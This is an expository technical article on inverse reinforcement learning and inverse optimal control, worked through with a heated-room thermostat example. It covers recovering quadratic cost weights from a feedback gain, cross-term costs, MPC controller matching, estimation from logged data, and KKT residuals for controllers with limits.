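# Inverse reinforcement learning for recovering the reward function of an existing controller

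## Controllers, costs and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function under which an observed behaviour would be optimal. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. Engineers mostly speak of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The behaviour may come from a person, an animal or a machine, including an existing controller. An existing controller is any device or program that already runs a system and whose behaviour someone can record, such as a thermostat, a factory regulator or a trained neural network. The reward or cost that the method returns is called the recovered reward, whether or not anyone intended it.

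Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control, and Abbeel and Ng (2017) list the two names as synonyms in their encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) argue in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* that the two subjects began separately and have since merged. They now differ mostly in how they model the system, with machine learning using a finite list of states and control using continuous equations. Arora and Doshi (2018) take a different view in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that inverse optimal control learns the map from states to actions and not the objective. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper of the control literature, where the problem was to find the objective.

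### A heated room

Take one heated room. Let x be the temperature's deviation from its setpoint in degrees, so that x = −2 means two degrees too cold. This number is the state, the summary of the present on which the future depends. Let u be the change in heating power, counted from the level that just holds the setpoint. This is the action. From one time step to the next the room follows the rule

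x_next = 0.9x + 0.1u

and this rule is the dynamics. With u = 0 the deviation shrinks by a tenth per step as the room drifts back, and each unit of extra heating adds a tenth of a degree to the next reading. (A real room also has people opening windows, and then the dynamics give probabilities for the next state instead of a single value.)

The existing controller applies u = −2x. A policy is any mapping from states to actions, and this one has the form u = −Kx, so a single number describes it, the feedback gain K = 2. Under this policy, the dynamics become x_next = 0.9x − 0.2x = 0.7x. A room two degrees too cold gets four units of extra heat and is 1.4 degrees too cold one step later, then 0.98, and so on towards zero.

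The controller's goal can be expressed by giving every step a cost such as qx² + ru², where q weights discomfort and r weights heating effort. The total cost of a policy is the sum over all future steps, and many formulations multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away counts for about a third of the same cost now. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) uses a discounted sum of this kind over an infinite horizon. In the room example, the deviation dies out, so the sum is finite without discounting, and the figures below omit discounting. In machine learning, the states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together are called a Markov decision process.

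### The forward problem and its reverse

The forward problem is to find the policy with the lowest total cost, given the dynamics and the cost weights. For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the solution is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which always has the form u = −Kx. With q = r = 1 in the room example, the best gain is about 0.38. Starting one degree off the setpoint, that policy has a total cost of about 4.45. Leaving the heating alone has a total cost of 5.26, and the existing controller, with its gain of 2, does worse at 9.80.

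So either the existing controller is poor, or equal weights misdescribe the trade-off it makes. In the inverse problem, we assume the second, hold the policy fixed and look for weights that make K = 2 the optimal gain. Any weights with q about 10.6 times r meet this condition.

For systems with many states, the numbers become matrices, but the inverse problem still reverses the forward one. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) defines both problems for dynamics x_next = Ax + Bu and a cost with weight matrices Q for the states, R for the actions and S for the final state. The forward problem is to find the optimal actions given A, B, Q, R and S. The inverse problem is to find the weights given A, B, the starting state and possibly noisy observations of the optimal states or actions. To keep the problem manageable, the paper sets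 S to zero and R to the identity matrix and recovers only Q. In the room example, this means fixing r = 1 and finding q.

An inverse method needs four inputs, of which the behaviour is the most visible. It can be given as the complete policy or as trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The complete policy is more informative. The formula u = −2x gives an action for every temperature, including those that never occurred, whereas a log from a mild winter covers only small deviations. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the recorded runs start from points throughout the state space.

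The dynamics are the second input. An action is optimal only in comparison with the alternatives, and without the 0.9 and the 0.1 the analyst cannot work out where the alternatives would have led. Wang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the dynamics in advance, including the random disturbances, but Arora and Doshi point out that this may not be true in practice.

Third, the method needs a family of costs to search. This is usually a weighted sum of features, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each feature φ is something the analyst can compute from the state and action, such as squared deviation, energy used, or the number of times the boiler switches on. The analyst picks the features and the method finds the weights, so the recovered cost cannot include a concern that no feature measures.

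The last input is an assumption about how well the controller optimises. The strictest version is that every recorded action is exactly optimal. Abbeel and Ng define the problem for behaviour that is optimal or nearly so, and Adams and colleagues note that some recent methods relax the assumption further. Some version of it is necessary, because the behaviour of a controller that might be arbitrarily bad is compatible with every cost function. Researchers call the observed agent the "expert", a term that implies this assumption.

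### Controllers with a cost, and controllers without one

The meaning of "recovering" a reward depends on where the controller came from. An LQR has an explicit cost, and so does model predictive control (MPC), in which a program uses a model of the system to plan over a limited horizon, applies the first action of the plan, and then plans again. In both cases a person set the weights in the cost. Recovering them means finding those weights up to a common factor, since doubling both q and r does not change the controller, and anyone with access to the design file can check the result.

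Even then, the weights may reveal less about the designer's aims than one would hope. In a 1965 report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler describe engineers who used the new software for the forward problem by "cut-and-try", entering one cost after another until the resulting controller looked good. The engineers relied on their own judgement of the controller and used the weights as a means of satisfying it. Abbeel and Ng later describe engineers similarly adjusting a reward until the optimal policy does the task they have in mind. A perfect recovery from such a controller would return only the weights the engineer settled on.

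A policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more, also has a reward behind it. But training can stop short of the optimum, and an inverse method that assumes optimality treats the resulting policy as the best possible. Suppose the training reward in the room weighted discomfort 10.6 times as heavily as effort, so that the ideal gain was 2, and training stopped at 1.5. The inverse calculation would then return a ratio of 6.5, which correctly describes the policy as it stands but not the reward used to train it.

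Many controllers were designed without a cost function. Rule-based controllers follow fixed if-then rules and schedules, such as "heat if below 20 degrees, stop at 21, lower the setpoint at ten in the evening". A PID controller adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and an installer tunes the three coefficients. Since these controllers have no original cost function to recover, inverse reinforcement learning constructs one under which the controller would have been optimal.

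That can be worthless because, as Obermayer and Muckler observe, any control system is optimal for some cost, even an unstable one. In the room example, the existing controller is optimal for the cost (u + 2x)², but this cost merely restates the policy, since it is zero whenever the heating does what the controller already does. They therefore admit only definitions of optimality that a control engineer would take seriously. They require that the actions can steer every state, that every state affects the control signal, and that disturbances die out. For a controller without a cost, then, the meaning of the answer comes mostly from restrictions that the analyst imposes beforehand.

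The control law u = −2x could come from an LQR design, a training run, or a proportional controller whose gain an installer left at 2 because the tenants stopped complaining. The logs would be identical in each case, so the same algorithm would return the same weights. Determining whether anyone ever intended the objective those weights express requires information from outside the data.

### Kalman, Russell, and Ng and Russell

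The control side of the subject dates from the early 1960s. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and a system's constraints, asked which criterion or criteria lead to that policy, and solved some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the problem in the form that later work took up, which is to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. The paper covers linear dynamics and a linear control law, both constant over time, with measurable states, a single control variable, and a quadratic cost with constant weights. The heated room meets all these conditions, but it runs in discrete steps.

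Kalman's central theorem is that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the size of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. Suppose the feedback loop is cut at one point and a signal of a given frequency is sent in. The return difference is the gap between that signal and the one that comes back round the loop, as a multiple of the signal sent in. Obermayer and Muckler restate the condition more practically as a requirement that adding the feedback reduce the effect of variations in the system's components. A stable controller can therefore fail to be optimal for any cost in a family if the family is narrow enough. Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, divide Kalman's question into whether any quadratic cost makes the given gain optimal and, if so, which quadratic costs do.

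In machine learning, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour. According to Adams and colleagues, Russell asked for the reward function that an agent optimises, given its behaviour over time in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching it, and a model of its environment. Russell offered no algorithm, but his formulation is closer than Kalman's to the position of an engineer who has a building's logs and no documentation, because it starts from observed behaviour instead of a known control law.

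*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms. It first characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, much as Kalman had asked for all performance indices. Two of the algorithms need the whole policy. One of these handles a table of rewards over finitely many states, and the other handles a weighted sum of features over a possibly infinite state space. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories but still requires the dynamics. In all three cases a large set of rewards fits the behaviour, so Ng and Russell added a heuristic that prefers the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. With this heuristic, the search becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly.

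### Why not simply copy the controller?

The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which copies the actions and ignores the reward. One chooses a flexible family of policies π(x; θ), often a neural network with parameters θ, and adjusts θ to minimise the average squared gap between the recorded action and the predicted one:

(1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − π(xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)‖²

where i runs over the M recorded runs and t over the steps in each. In the room this is a regression of u on x, and it returns −2. It needs no dynamics, no family of costs and no assumption that the controller optimises anything. Someone who wants a second copy of the controller for the same room, under the same conditions, should probably stop there.

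A recovered reward is useful when something has to change, for example when the controller needs retuning. If energy becomes more expensive and the owner decides that heating effort should count twice as much, doubling r and solving the forward problem again lowers the gain from 2 to about 1.3. A cloned policy has no r to double, so the owner would have to turn its gain down by hand and guess how far.

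The recovered cost can also be used to design a controller for a different system. Suppose the same heater is in a small cabin, where it has ten times the effect, so that x_next = 0.9x + u. The copied law u = −2x gives x_next = −1.1x, so the cabin swings between too cold and too hot, a little further each time. Re-optimising the recovered cost for the cabin's dynamics gives a gain of about 0.83, which removes over nine-tenths of the deviation in one step. Adams and colleagues and Arora and Doshi both count such transfer among the advantages of a reward over a policy. The example assumes that the cabin's occupants want the same trade-off, and that the recovered cost is the right one among the many that explain the controller's behaviour in the original room.

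The remaining use is to explain the controller. A gain of 2 describes what the controller does, while a ratio of 10.6 expresses a trade-off between comfort and effort that an owner can accept or object to. Obermayer and Muckler had the same purpose in 1965, but the controllers they studied were people. They took published mathematical models of people steering aircraft and similar systems and computed the costs under which those models would be optimal. The data were inconclusive, since some of the models did not fit the theory, though a few trends were consistent with operators who optimise.

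Cloning can also fail when nobody has deliberately changed the system. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the copy has had less training data and errs again. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the system is stable both with and without its controller. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes a copy's error on the states the expert visits from its error along the path it produces itself, and a small error of the first kind does not guarantee a small error of the second. The heated room does not show this effect, because a copy that learns a gain of 1.95 gives x_next = 0.705x, and nobody would notice the difference. On a simulated inverted pendulum, which is harder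 to control, Wang and colleagues found that controllers rebuilt from a recovered cost withstood unfamiliar conditions and errors in the modelled dynamics better than cloned ones.

Whether recovering the reward works better than copying the policy depends on the reward and the dynamics. Adams and colleagues report 2013 experiments in which Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared policies computed from recovered rewards with directly copied ones. The recovered rewards did clearly better when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed, but when the reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed the same, estimating it only added error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* gives preliminary evidence that recordings with good coverage of the state space prevent errors from compounding, even in unstable systems. This matters more for machines than for people, because an engineer can often feed an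 existing controller any state and record the action it returns, which a human demonstrator would not tolerate.

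## Recovering quadratic weights from a linear feedback law

The ratio of 10.6 for the heated room comes from running the LQR calculation backwards, which is easier than running it forwards.

### From the gain to the weights

Write the room's dynamics as x_next = ax + bu, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and fix r = 1. The lowest total cost from a deviation x has the form Px², because doubling the starting deviation doubles every later deviation and action and so quadruples the cost. The best action minimises the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost of everything that follows:

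qx² + u² + P(ax + bu)²

At the minimum, a little more heating costs exactly as much now as it saves later. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero and substituting u = −Kx gives

K = bP(a − bK)

A second equation follows because Px² is itself the total cost, so it must equal the expression above at the best u. After some algebra this becomes

P = q + a²P − abPK

Together these two conditions make up the Riccati equation. In the forward problem K and P are both unknown, and eliminating K leaves a quadratic equation in P. In the inverse problem K is simply the number 2, so both equations are linear and the analyst solves one after the other:

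P = K/(b(a − bK)) = 2/(0.1 × 0.7) = 28.57

q = P(1 − a² + abK) = 28.57 × 0.37 = 10.57

Adding up the costs confirms the result. If the temperature starts one degree off, the first step has a cost of 10.57 for discomfort plus 4 for heating. Each later step's cost is 0.49 times the previous one, so the total is 28.57.

The weight q sets the penalty on discomfort relative to heating effort. Being one degree off for one step carries the same penalty as √10.57, or about 3.25, units of extra heating for one step. Because both terms are squared, being two degrees off is penalized four times as much as being one degree off. The value of q depends on the room as well as the gain. In a better insulated room with a = 0.98, the same gain of 2 would give q = 6.0.

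With several states and inputs the same two conditions hold for matrices, where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix:

RK = BᵀP(A − BK)

P = Q + AᵀP(A − BK)

With K fixed, these equations are linear in P, Q and R. Q and P must also be positive semidefinite, so that no state has a negative cost, and R must be positive definite, so that every nonzero action has a positive cost. Finding matrices that meet these conditions is a semidefinite program, which reliable software can solve. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) takes this program from a 1994 textbook by Boyd and others. The program has a solution exactly when K is optimal for some quadratic cost without cross terms, which multiply a state by an action.

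The room example was unusually simple, with one known gain and one unknown weight. A system with four states and one input has four numbers in its gain but ten independent entries in Q. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) shows that a linear policy with n states and m inputs can determine at most mn cost parameters. When Q has more independent entries than that, the solver returns one of many possible answers, unless the analyst has restricted Q beforehand, for instance to a diagonal matrix.

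### Gains that no such cost explains

For the room's values of a and b, the two formulas combine into

q = K(19 + 9K)/(9 − K)

The deviation decays to zero whenever 0.9 − 0.1K lies between −1 and 1, so every gain K between −1 and 19 is stable. Within that range, q is non-negative only when 0 ≤ K < 9. More than half of the stable controllers are therefore not optimal for any cost of the form qx² + u² with q ≥ 0.

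A controller with K = −0.5 cuts the heating when the room is cold. The room still recovers, because its natural drift back is stronger than the controller's effect, but the formula returns q = −0.76, which rewards discomfort. A gain of 9 removes the whole deviation in one step, and no finite q makes this optimal if heating is penalized at all. As K approaches 9, q rises steeply, from 728 at K = 8 to more than 8,800 at K = 8.9.

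Gains above 9 overshoot the setpoint. If a room is one degree too cold, K = 12 leaves it 0.3 degrees too warm a step later, while K = 6 leaves it 0.3 degrees too cold. Both temperatures have the same future cost because they are equally far from the setpoint, but K = 12 uses twice the heating. It therefore cannot be optimal for any value of q.

This upper limit exists only because the room runs in discrete steps. In continuous time every gain from zero upwards is optimal for some q, as Kalman's condition on the return difference implies. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derives that condition, for one input, from the identity

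|1 + L|² = 1 + |G|²/r

Here 1 + L is the return difference at a given frequency, and G measures how strongly an input at that frequency moves the quantity that the cost penalises. The last term cannot be negative, so the magnitude of 1 + L is at least one.

With more than one state, a controller can fail to be optimal for any Q and R for reasons unrelated to overshooting. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) gives a small example that can be read as two rooms. Each room loses half its temperature deviation per step, the only heater is in the first room, and the controller sets it by the temperature of the second. The system is stable, but no Q and R explain the controller. If the first room's temperature mattered, an optimal controller would respond to it, and if it didn't, there would be no reason to run the heater,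 which affects only that room.

### Cross terms make every stable controller optimal

More linear controllers can be optimal once the cost may contain cross terms. For the room, the cost becomes qx² + 2sxu + ru², and for larger systems a matrix S collects the cross terms. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that every stabilising linear controller is optimal for some positive-definite cost of this form, meaning one that is above zero unless the state and action are both zero. The only condition on the system is that some linear controller can stabilise it. According to Hartley and Maciejowski (2011), in *Designing MPC controllers by reverse-engineering existing LTI controllers*, Kreindler and Jameson had noted in 1972 that costs with cross terms can reproduce any gain. The later result adds positive definiteness, which excludes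 costs that are zero whenever the action matches the controller's feedback law.

The proof constructs the cost, and the overshooting controller K = 12 shows how.

1. Let v = u + 12x be the departure from the controller's rule. In terms of v, the dynamics are x_next = −0.3x + 0.1v, and the existing controller is the policy v = 0.
2. Choose any positive cost on the state, say x². Under v = 0 its total is x²/(1 − 0.09), or 1.099x². The sum is finite because the controller is stable.
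3. Add a cross term between x and v that exactly cancels whatever a small departure would save or cost later. Here the term is 0.066xv. The total cost of departing once by v is then 1.099x² plus a positive multiple of v², so v = 0 is the best choice.
4. Add a term in v² large enough to keep the whole cost positive. Anything above 0.0011v² is enough, and v² itself will do.
5. Substitute v = u + 12x to return to the original variables.

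The result is 145.8x² + 24.1xu + u², for which the optimal gain is 12. The general proof follows the same steps with matrices in place of these numbers.

This cost is a peculiar statement of what someone wants. Apart from small corrections, it is the sum of (u + 12x)² and x², so nearly all of it penalizes deviations from the rule u = −12x. In a cold room x is negative, so the term 24.1xu lowers the cost whenever the heater runs harder, whether or not the heat does any good. The cost is essentially the trivial one from the previous section, which restated the policy as a squared difference, in a form that passes a stricter test.

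Zanon and Bemporad compute such costs with a semidefinite program that solves for Q, S, R and P under the Riccati conditions, with the gain held fixed. Since infinitely many costs satisfy these conditions, the program picks one that keeps the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the cost matrix low. A low ratio means that the cost weights no direction vastly more than another, which reduces rounding errors in later computations. This criterion is purely numerical, so it gives no reason to think that a designer had the chosen matrix in mind. They also found that some solvers failed on this program, while an equivalent version that starts from a penalty on deviations from the existing feedback law always worked.

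One example is a PID controller rewritten as a linear law on past outputs and inputs. For one set of tuning coefficients, a cost without cross terms reproduces the controller exactly. For a second stabilising law on the same system, no such cost exists, but the program finds a cost that works once the cross-term weight S is allowed to be nonzero. Another example uses the heated room's a and b with a gain of −2, which makes the deviation grow by a tenth per step. The procedure can still return a positive-definite cost, but the optimal gain for that cost is about −0.09. An analyst should therefore check that the controller is stable before trusting the output, or at least solve the forward problem afterwards and compare the resulting gain with the original.

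If the family of costs includes cross terms, the theorem implies that every stable linear controller, including the thermostat in the wrong room, minimises some cost in the family. Finding such a cost is therefore no evidence that anyone designed the controller to minimise it. Without cross terms, some controllers minimise no cost in the family. In the heated room, however, these are only the controllers that overshoot, cancel the whole deviation in one step or heat in the wrong direction, and a competent installer would avoid all three without thinking about costs.

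### Controller matching

Controller matching can use recovered weights whether or not anyone intended them. Engineers like MPC because it respects limits, such as the maximum power of a heater or the highest safe temperature of a reactor. Hartley and Maciejowski point out that these limits are usually obvious, but that expressing the remaining aims as a cost is often unintuitive, especially when many inputs affect many outputs. The plant may already have a linear controller that works well except near the limits. Controller matching recovers a cost from that controller and uses it in an MPC program, which then reproduces the old behaviour whenever no limit is active.

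Di Cairano and Bemporad (2010) posed the problem in this form in *Model Predictive Control Tuning by Controller Matching*, because MPC design usually neglects properties such as robustness to small disturbances, which linear design methods handle well. According to Hartley and Maciejowski, the method lets the weights vary along the planning horizon, so it reproduces a wider range of gains than fixed weights would. But it uses no cross terms, and Zanon and Bemporad note that it can match some controllers only approximately.

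Matching the original controller also depends on the final cost in the plan. In the heated room with q = 10.57 and r = 1, a program that plans five steps ahead and ignores later costs has a gain of 1.84, because heating late in the plan has too little time to offset its own cost. Adding a final cost of 28.57x², where 28.57 is the recovered P, accounts for the costs after the fifth step and restores the gain of 2. Zanon and Bemporad therefore calculate the weights and the final cost together.

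Real controllers rarely measure the full state. A boiler controller may measure one water temperature but not the temperature of the walls. In *Designing Output-Feedback Predictive Controllers by Reverse-Engineering Existing LTI Controllers*, Hartley and Maciejowski split the old controller into an observer that estimates the state from sensor readings and a gain that acts on the estimate. They then recover a cost for the gain alone. The split is not unique. Different splits give identical behaviour away from the limits but different state estimates, and so different predictions of when a limit will take effect.

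The simplest cost is again the trivial penalty on departures from the existing feedback law. The usual stability proof for model predictive control does not cover this cost, because the proof requires a cost that grows with distance from the target. One remedy is to add a penalty on the state, and another is to choose a cost with the smallest possible cross terms. The 2011 report tried the approach on a satellite with redundant thrusters, an inverted pendulum and a large airliner.

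Costs that produce the same gain can lead to different behaviour once a limit is active. Zanon and Bemporad show that the matched MPC then minimises its squared departures from the old controller over the whole plan, weighted by a matrix Γ. Many values of Γ produce the same gain, so the old controller's behaviour away from limits can't show which to use. In their example, three inputs drive one state, and the old controller would push that state to 0.92 when the limit is 0.7. With equal weights in Γ, each input moves by 0.73 to prevent this. If Γ weights the second input a hundred times as heavily, that input moves by only 0.01 and the other two by 1.09 each. An engineer who recovers weights for an MPC program is therefore also choosing how the controller responds when a limit is active, even if they don't notice.

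Matching an MPC to the old controller can work much better than clipping that controller's output. In the same paper's PID simulation, the original controller broke limits on both the input and the output. Clipping the input left the output unstable, while the matched MPC stayed within every limit and returned to the PID's behaviour once it was safe. A matched cost cannot make up for an inaccurate model, however. In a simulated chemical reactor, the version with linear dynamics still exceeded the temperature limit because its predictions were inaccurate, and only a version with the full nonlinear model stayed below it.

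*Model Predictive Control Tuning by Inverse Matching for a Wave Energy Converter* applies the idea to a machine that draws power from waves. The linear law that extracts the most power is already known, but it ignores the machine's limits on force and stroke. In simulation, the matched MPC followed this law while staying within those limits. For short horizons, the paper derives the weights by formula, without numerical search. *Model Predictive Control Tuning by Monte Carlo Simulation and Controller Matching* (2022) first tunes a new, simple proportional-integral controller over many computationally light simulations, then transfers the result to MPC by matching. *Initial tuning of predictive controllers by reverse engineering* (2009) treats the matched controller as a starting point for further tuning, which is probably how most plants would use it.

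### Estimating the weights from recorded data

When the gain K is not known exactly and only logs are available, the obvious procedure is to estimate K by a least-squares regression of the actions on the states, then solve for the weights. Nguyen and Dao do this with R chosen in advance and Q unknown, but find that the exact equations may have no solution when the estimated gain is slightly wrong. They therefore minimise the squared mismatch in the equations instead of solving them exactly. Their new controller uses the optimal gain for the recovered cost instead of the estimated gain, because a noisy estimate might not stabilise the system. Li and colleagues similarly compute a best-fitting cost when no exact one exists, for controllers with a fixed end time.

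An error in the estimated gain distorts the recovered weight q more when the controller is aggressive. In the heated room, estimating 2.05 instead of 2 raises q by 4.5 percent, from 10.57 to 11.05. For an aggressive controller with K = 8, an estimate of 8.1 is proportionally half as wrong but raises q by 14 percent, from 728 to 827. This happens because large changes in q hardly affect the controller's behavior when the gain is near its upper limit.

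Noise can also bias the estimate, and more data does not remove the bias. Suppose the log comes from a different thermometer than the one the controller uses, and its errors have a tenth of the variance of the true deviations. As the log grows, the regression converges to a gain of about 1.82, which gives a q of 8.95. This bias disappears if the log contains the same readings that the controller acted on. A statistically consistent estimator approaches the true value as data accumulate. Zhang and colleagues note that several popular methods, which look for the cost that least violates the conditions for optimality, are not consistent. For problems with a fixed end time and R set to the identity, they prove that Q is unique if the horizon is at least two steps longer than the number of states, and they construct a consistent estimator for it.

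An infinite horizon suits a thermostat better but is less favourable for recovering the weights. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, show that Q is then generally not unique even with R fixed. Their method gives a consistent estimate of the gain from noisy observations of the state alone, using a convex optimisation whose size does not grow with the amount of data. The gain is enough to predict the same controller's behaviour in the same system, but not to identify its priorities.

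When data are scarce, assuming the controller is optimal can improve the estimate of its gain. Palan and colleagues fit a gain to a few noisy demonstrations while requiring it to be optimal for some Q and R, which they call a Kalman constraint. Their algorithm adjusts the gain and the cost in turn, holding the other fixed. In simulations with four states and two inputs, ordinary regression on few demonstrations sometimes returned an unstable controller, but the constrained method never did. The improvement depends on the demonstrator being an LQR controller or close to one. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) warns that the constraint otherwise biases the fit. For a heated room whose true gain is 12, the constrained estimate would stay below 9 even if the logged data clearly supported a higher value.

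Most of this work fixes R, which is harmless for a single input because it only sets the scale. With a gas boiler and an electric heater, setting R to the identity penalizes a unit of either input equally, but their relative penalty may be what the analyst wanted to find out. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, recover R from the feedback matrix of a controller with a fixed end time. If the state and final weights are known, R is unique exactly when the rows of the feedback matrix, one for each input, are linearly independent over the whole period. Otherwise some combination of inputs never varies, as when two heaters always move in the same proportion, and the data cannot determine the weight on that combination. The paper gives a formula for R when it is unique and the full set of solutions when it is not. However, few analysts who do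 not know R will know the state weights, and the derivation assumes that the feedback matrix is exact.

Unknown dynamics cause a more basic difficulty. While the existing controller runs the heated room, every recorded action is −2 times the deviation and every next deviation is 0.7 times the last. The true values a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 fit this record perfectly, but so do a = 1.1 with b = 0.2 and a = 0.8 with b = 0.05, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the three pairs. The second pair would make q equal to 3.3, and the third would make it 25.

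Nguyen and Dao avoid the problem by using a second set of data, collected while someone drives the system with deliberately varied inputs. Their method then finds the cost without estimating the dynamics, and they demonstrate it on a simulated power system. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) instead estimates the dynamics and both weight matrices from a single expert trajectory, provided the trajectory is varied enough to determine the feedback law. If the expert is not exactly an LQR controller, the method is designed to find the closest linear-quadratic approximation. Given the arithmetic above, a constant feedback law does not determine a and b, so the matrices the method returns are best treated as one explanation consistent with the data.

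A gain that changes over time can supply the missing information. If the room's controller were planning for a fixed closing time with no final cost, its gain would be 1.84 with five steps left and zero at the last step. The deviation would be multiplied by 0.716 and 0.9 at those steps, and these factors, together with the gains, determine both a and b. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) develops this into a method that recovers the true dynamics and weights together, up to scale, from noisy trajectories. The method assumes that the final weight is a known multiple of Q.

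Their analysis defines an index for each of the three stages at which the recovery can fail. The first measures whether the recorded states cover all directions, the second whether the gain varies enough to separate A from B, and the third whether different weights would produce distinguishable behaviour. An analyst can estimate all three from the data, and the error bounds grow rapidly as any of them approaches zero. For a thermostat that runs indefinitely with a constant gain, the second index is zero, so the dynamics have to come from a building model or from an experiment in which someone overrides the controller.

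## Recovering the cost of a controller with limits and a planning horizon

The linear formulas assume that the heater can deliver any output the law u = −2x requires. If u is in kilowatts and the heater can add at most 6 kW above the level that holds the setpoint, it can follow the law only down to three degrees too cold. At four or five degrees too cold, it still adds 6 kW. An analyst who regresses the actions on five readings, taken at one to five degrees too cold, gets a gain of 1.49 instead of 2. The LQR formula then gives q = 6.4 instead of 10.57, which makes the owner seem to care less about comfort, although the lower value comes from the heater's limit.

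MPC programs include such limits explicitly, often with comfort bounds on the temperature, and plan over a finite horizon. Recovering their cost functions requires both optimality conditions that account for limits and attention to which part of each plan the log contains.

### A heater at full power

The simplest predictive controller looks one step ahead. At each reading x it picks the heating u that minimises

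q(x_next)² + u², with x_next = 0.9x + 0.1u and u ≤ 6

Suppose the log shows x = −1 and u = 2, so that x_next = −0.7. The heater was not at either of its limits, so the derivative of the cost with respect to u must be zero. This gives 4 − 0.14q = 0, or q ≈ 28.57.

That is the number P from the LQR calculation, where it accounted for all the later costs of the next temperature. A one-step planner has to include all of those costs in a single weight. The weights 28.57 and 10.57 therefore describe the same behaviour under different assumptions about the horizon, which is one reason a misjudged horizon distorts the recovered weight.

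For the reading x = −5 with u = 6, x_next = −3.9 and the derivative is 12 − 0.78q. The heater was already at its maximum, so optimality requires only that more heating would not have raised the cost. The derivative must therefore be zero or negative, which gives q ≥ 15.4. Without the limit, the best heating power would be 10 kW for q = 28.57 and 41 kW for q = 1,000, but with it the log shows 6 kW in both cases. An analyst who ignores the limit sets the derivative to zero and gets q = 15.4, about half the true value.

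A comfort bound distorts the answer in the opposite direction. If the next reading may be at most half a degree too cold, the planner has to apply at least 4 kW at x = −1, whatever its weights. If it applies exactly 4 kW, the ordinary equation would return q = 80, but the observation shows only that q is at most 80, since with a higher weight the planner would have applied more heat.

A reading taken with the controller at a limit gives only an inequality for q, and the bound is tighter when the reading is closer to the point where the controller first reaches that limit. A saturated reading at four degrees too cold raises the lower bound to 20. At three degrees, where the heater only just reaches full power, the bound is 28.57. If the room were always at least five degrees too cold, q could be anything above 15.4, however long the log ran.

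The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions put this reasoning in general form. They attach to each limit a number λ, called a multiplier, which is the rate at which the cost would fall if someone loosened the limit. For the heater there are four conditions:

- 0.2q·x_next + 2u + λ = 0. This is stationarity: any remaining wish for more heat must be balanced by the multiplier.
- u ≤ 6. The action respects the limit.
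- λ ≥ 0. Loosening a limit can never make the best plan worse.
- λ(u − 6) = 0. This is complementary slackness: a limit that the controller has not reached has a multiplier of zero.

At x = −5 with q = 28.57, λ is 10.3, so a slightly larger heater would reduce the cost at a rate of 10.3 per kilowatt. If the cost and the limits are convex and a mild technical condition holds, an action is optimal exactly when some set of multipliers satisfies all four conditions.

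### The KKT residual

Once x and u are recorded numbers, the unknowns q and λ enter these equations only linearly. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, turned this fact into a general method:

1. Write the cost as a weighted sum of chosen convex functions, and fix one of the weights at 1.
2. Give each limit its own unknown, non-negative multiplier at every observation.
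3. Compute two residuals for each observation: the amount by which stationarity misses zero, and the product of the multiplier and the distance to the limit.
4. Find the weights and multipliers that minimise the total of the residuals, for instance their sum of squares.

The fitting problem is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum efficiently without running the controller's own optimisation. Fixing one weight is essential, because otherwise a zero cost with zero multipliers would fit any data perfectly. In the room example, the weight on u² is fixed at 1.

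For the two room observations, the stationarity residuals are 4 − 0.14q + λ₁ and 12 − 0.78q + λ₂. The slackness residuals are −4λ₁ and zero, because the second reading is at the limit. All four vanish at q = 28.57, λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 10.3. The saturated reading does not affect q, because λ₂ can take whatever value makes that reading's stationarity residual zero. In a larger problem, large residuals at the best fit are a sign that the controller is not minimising any cost in the chosen family.

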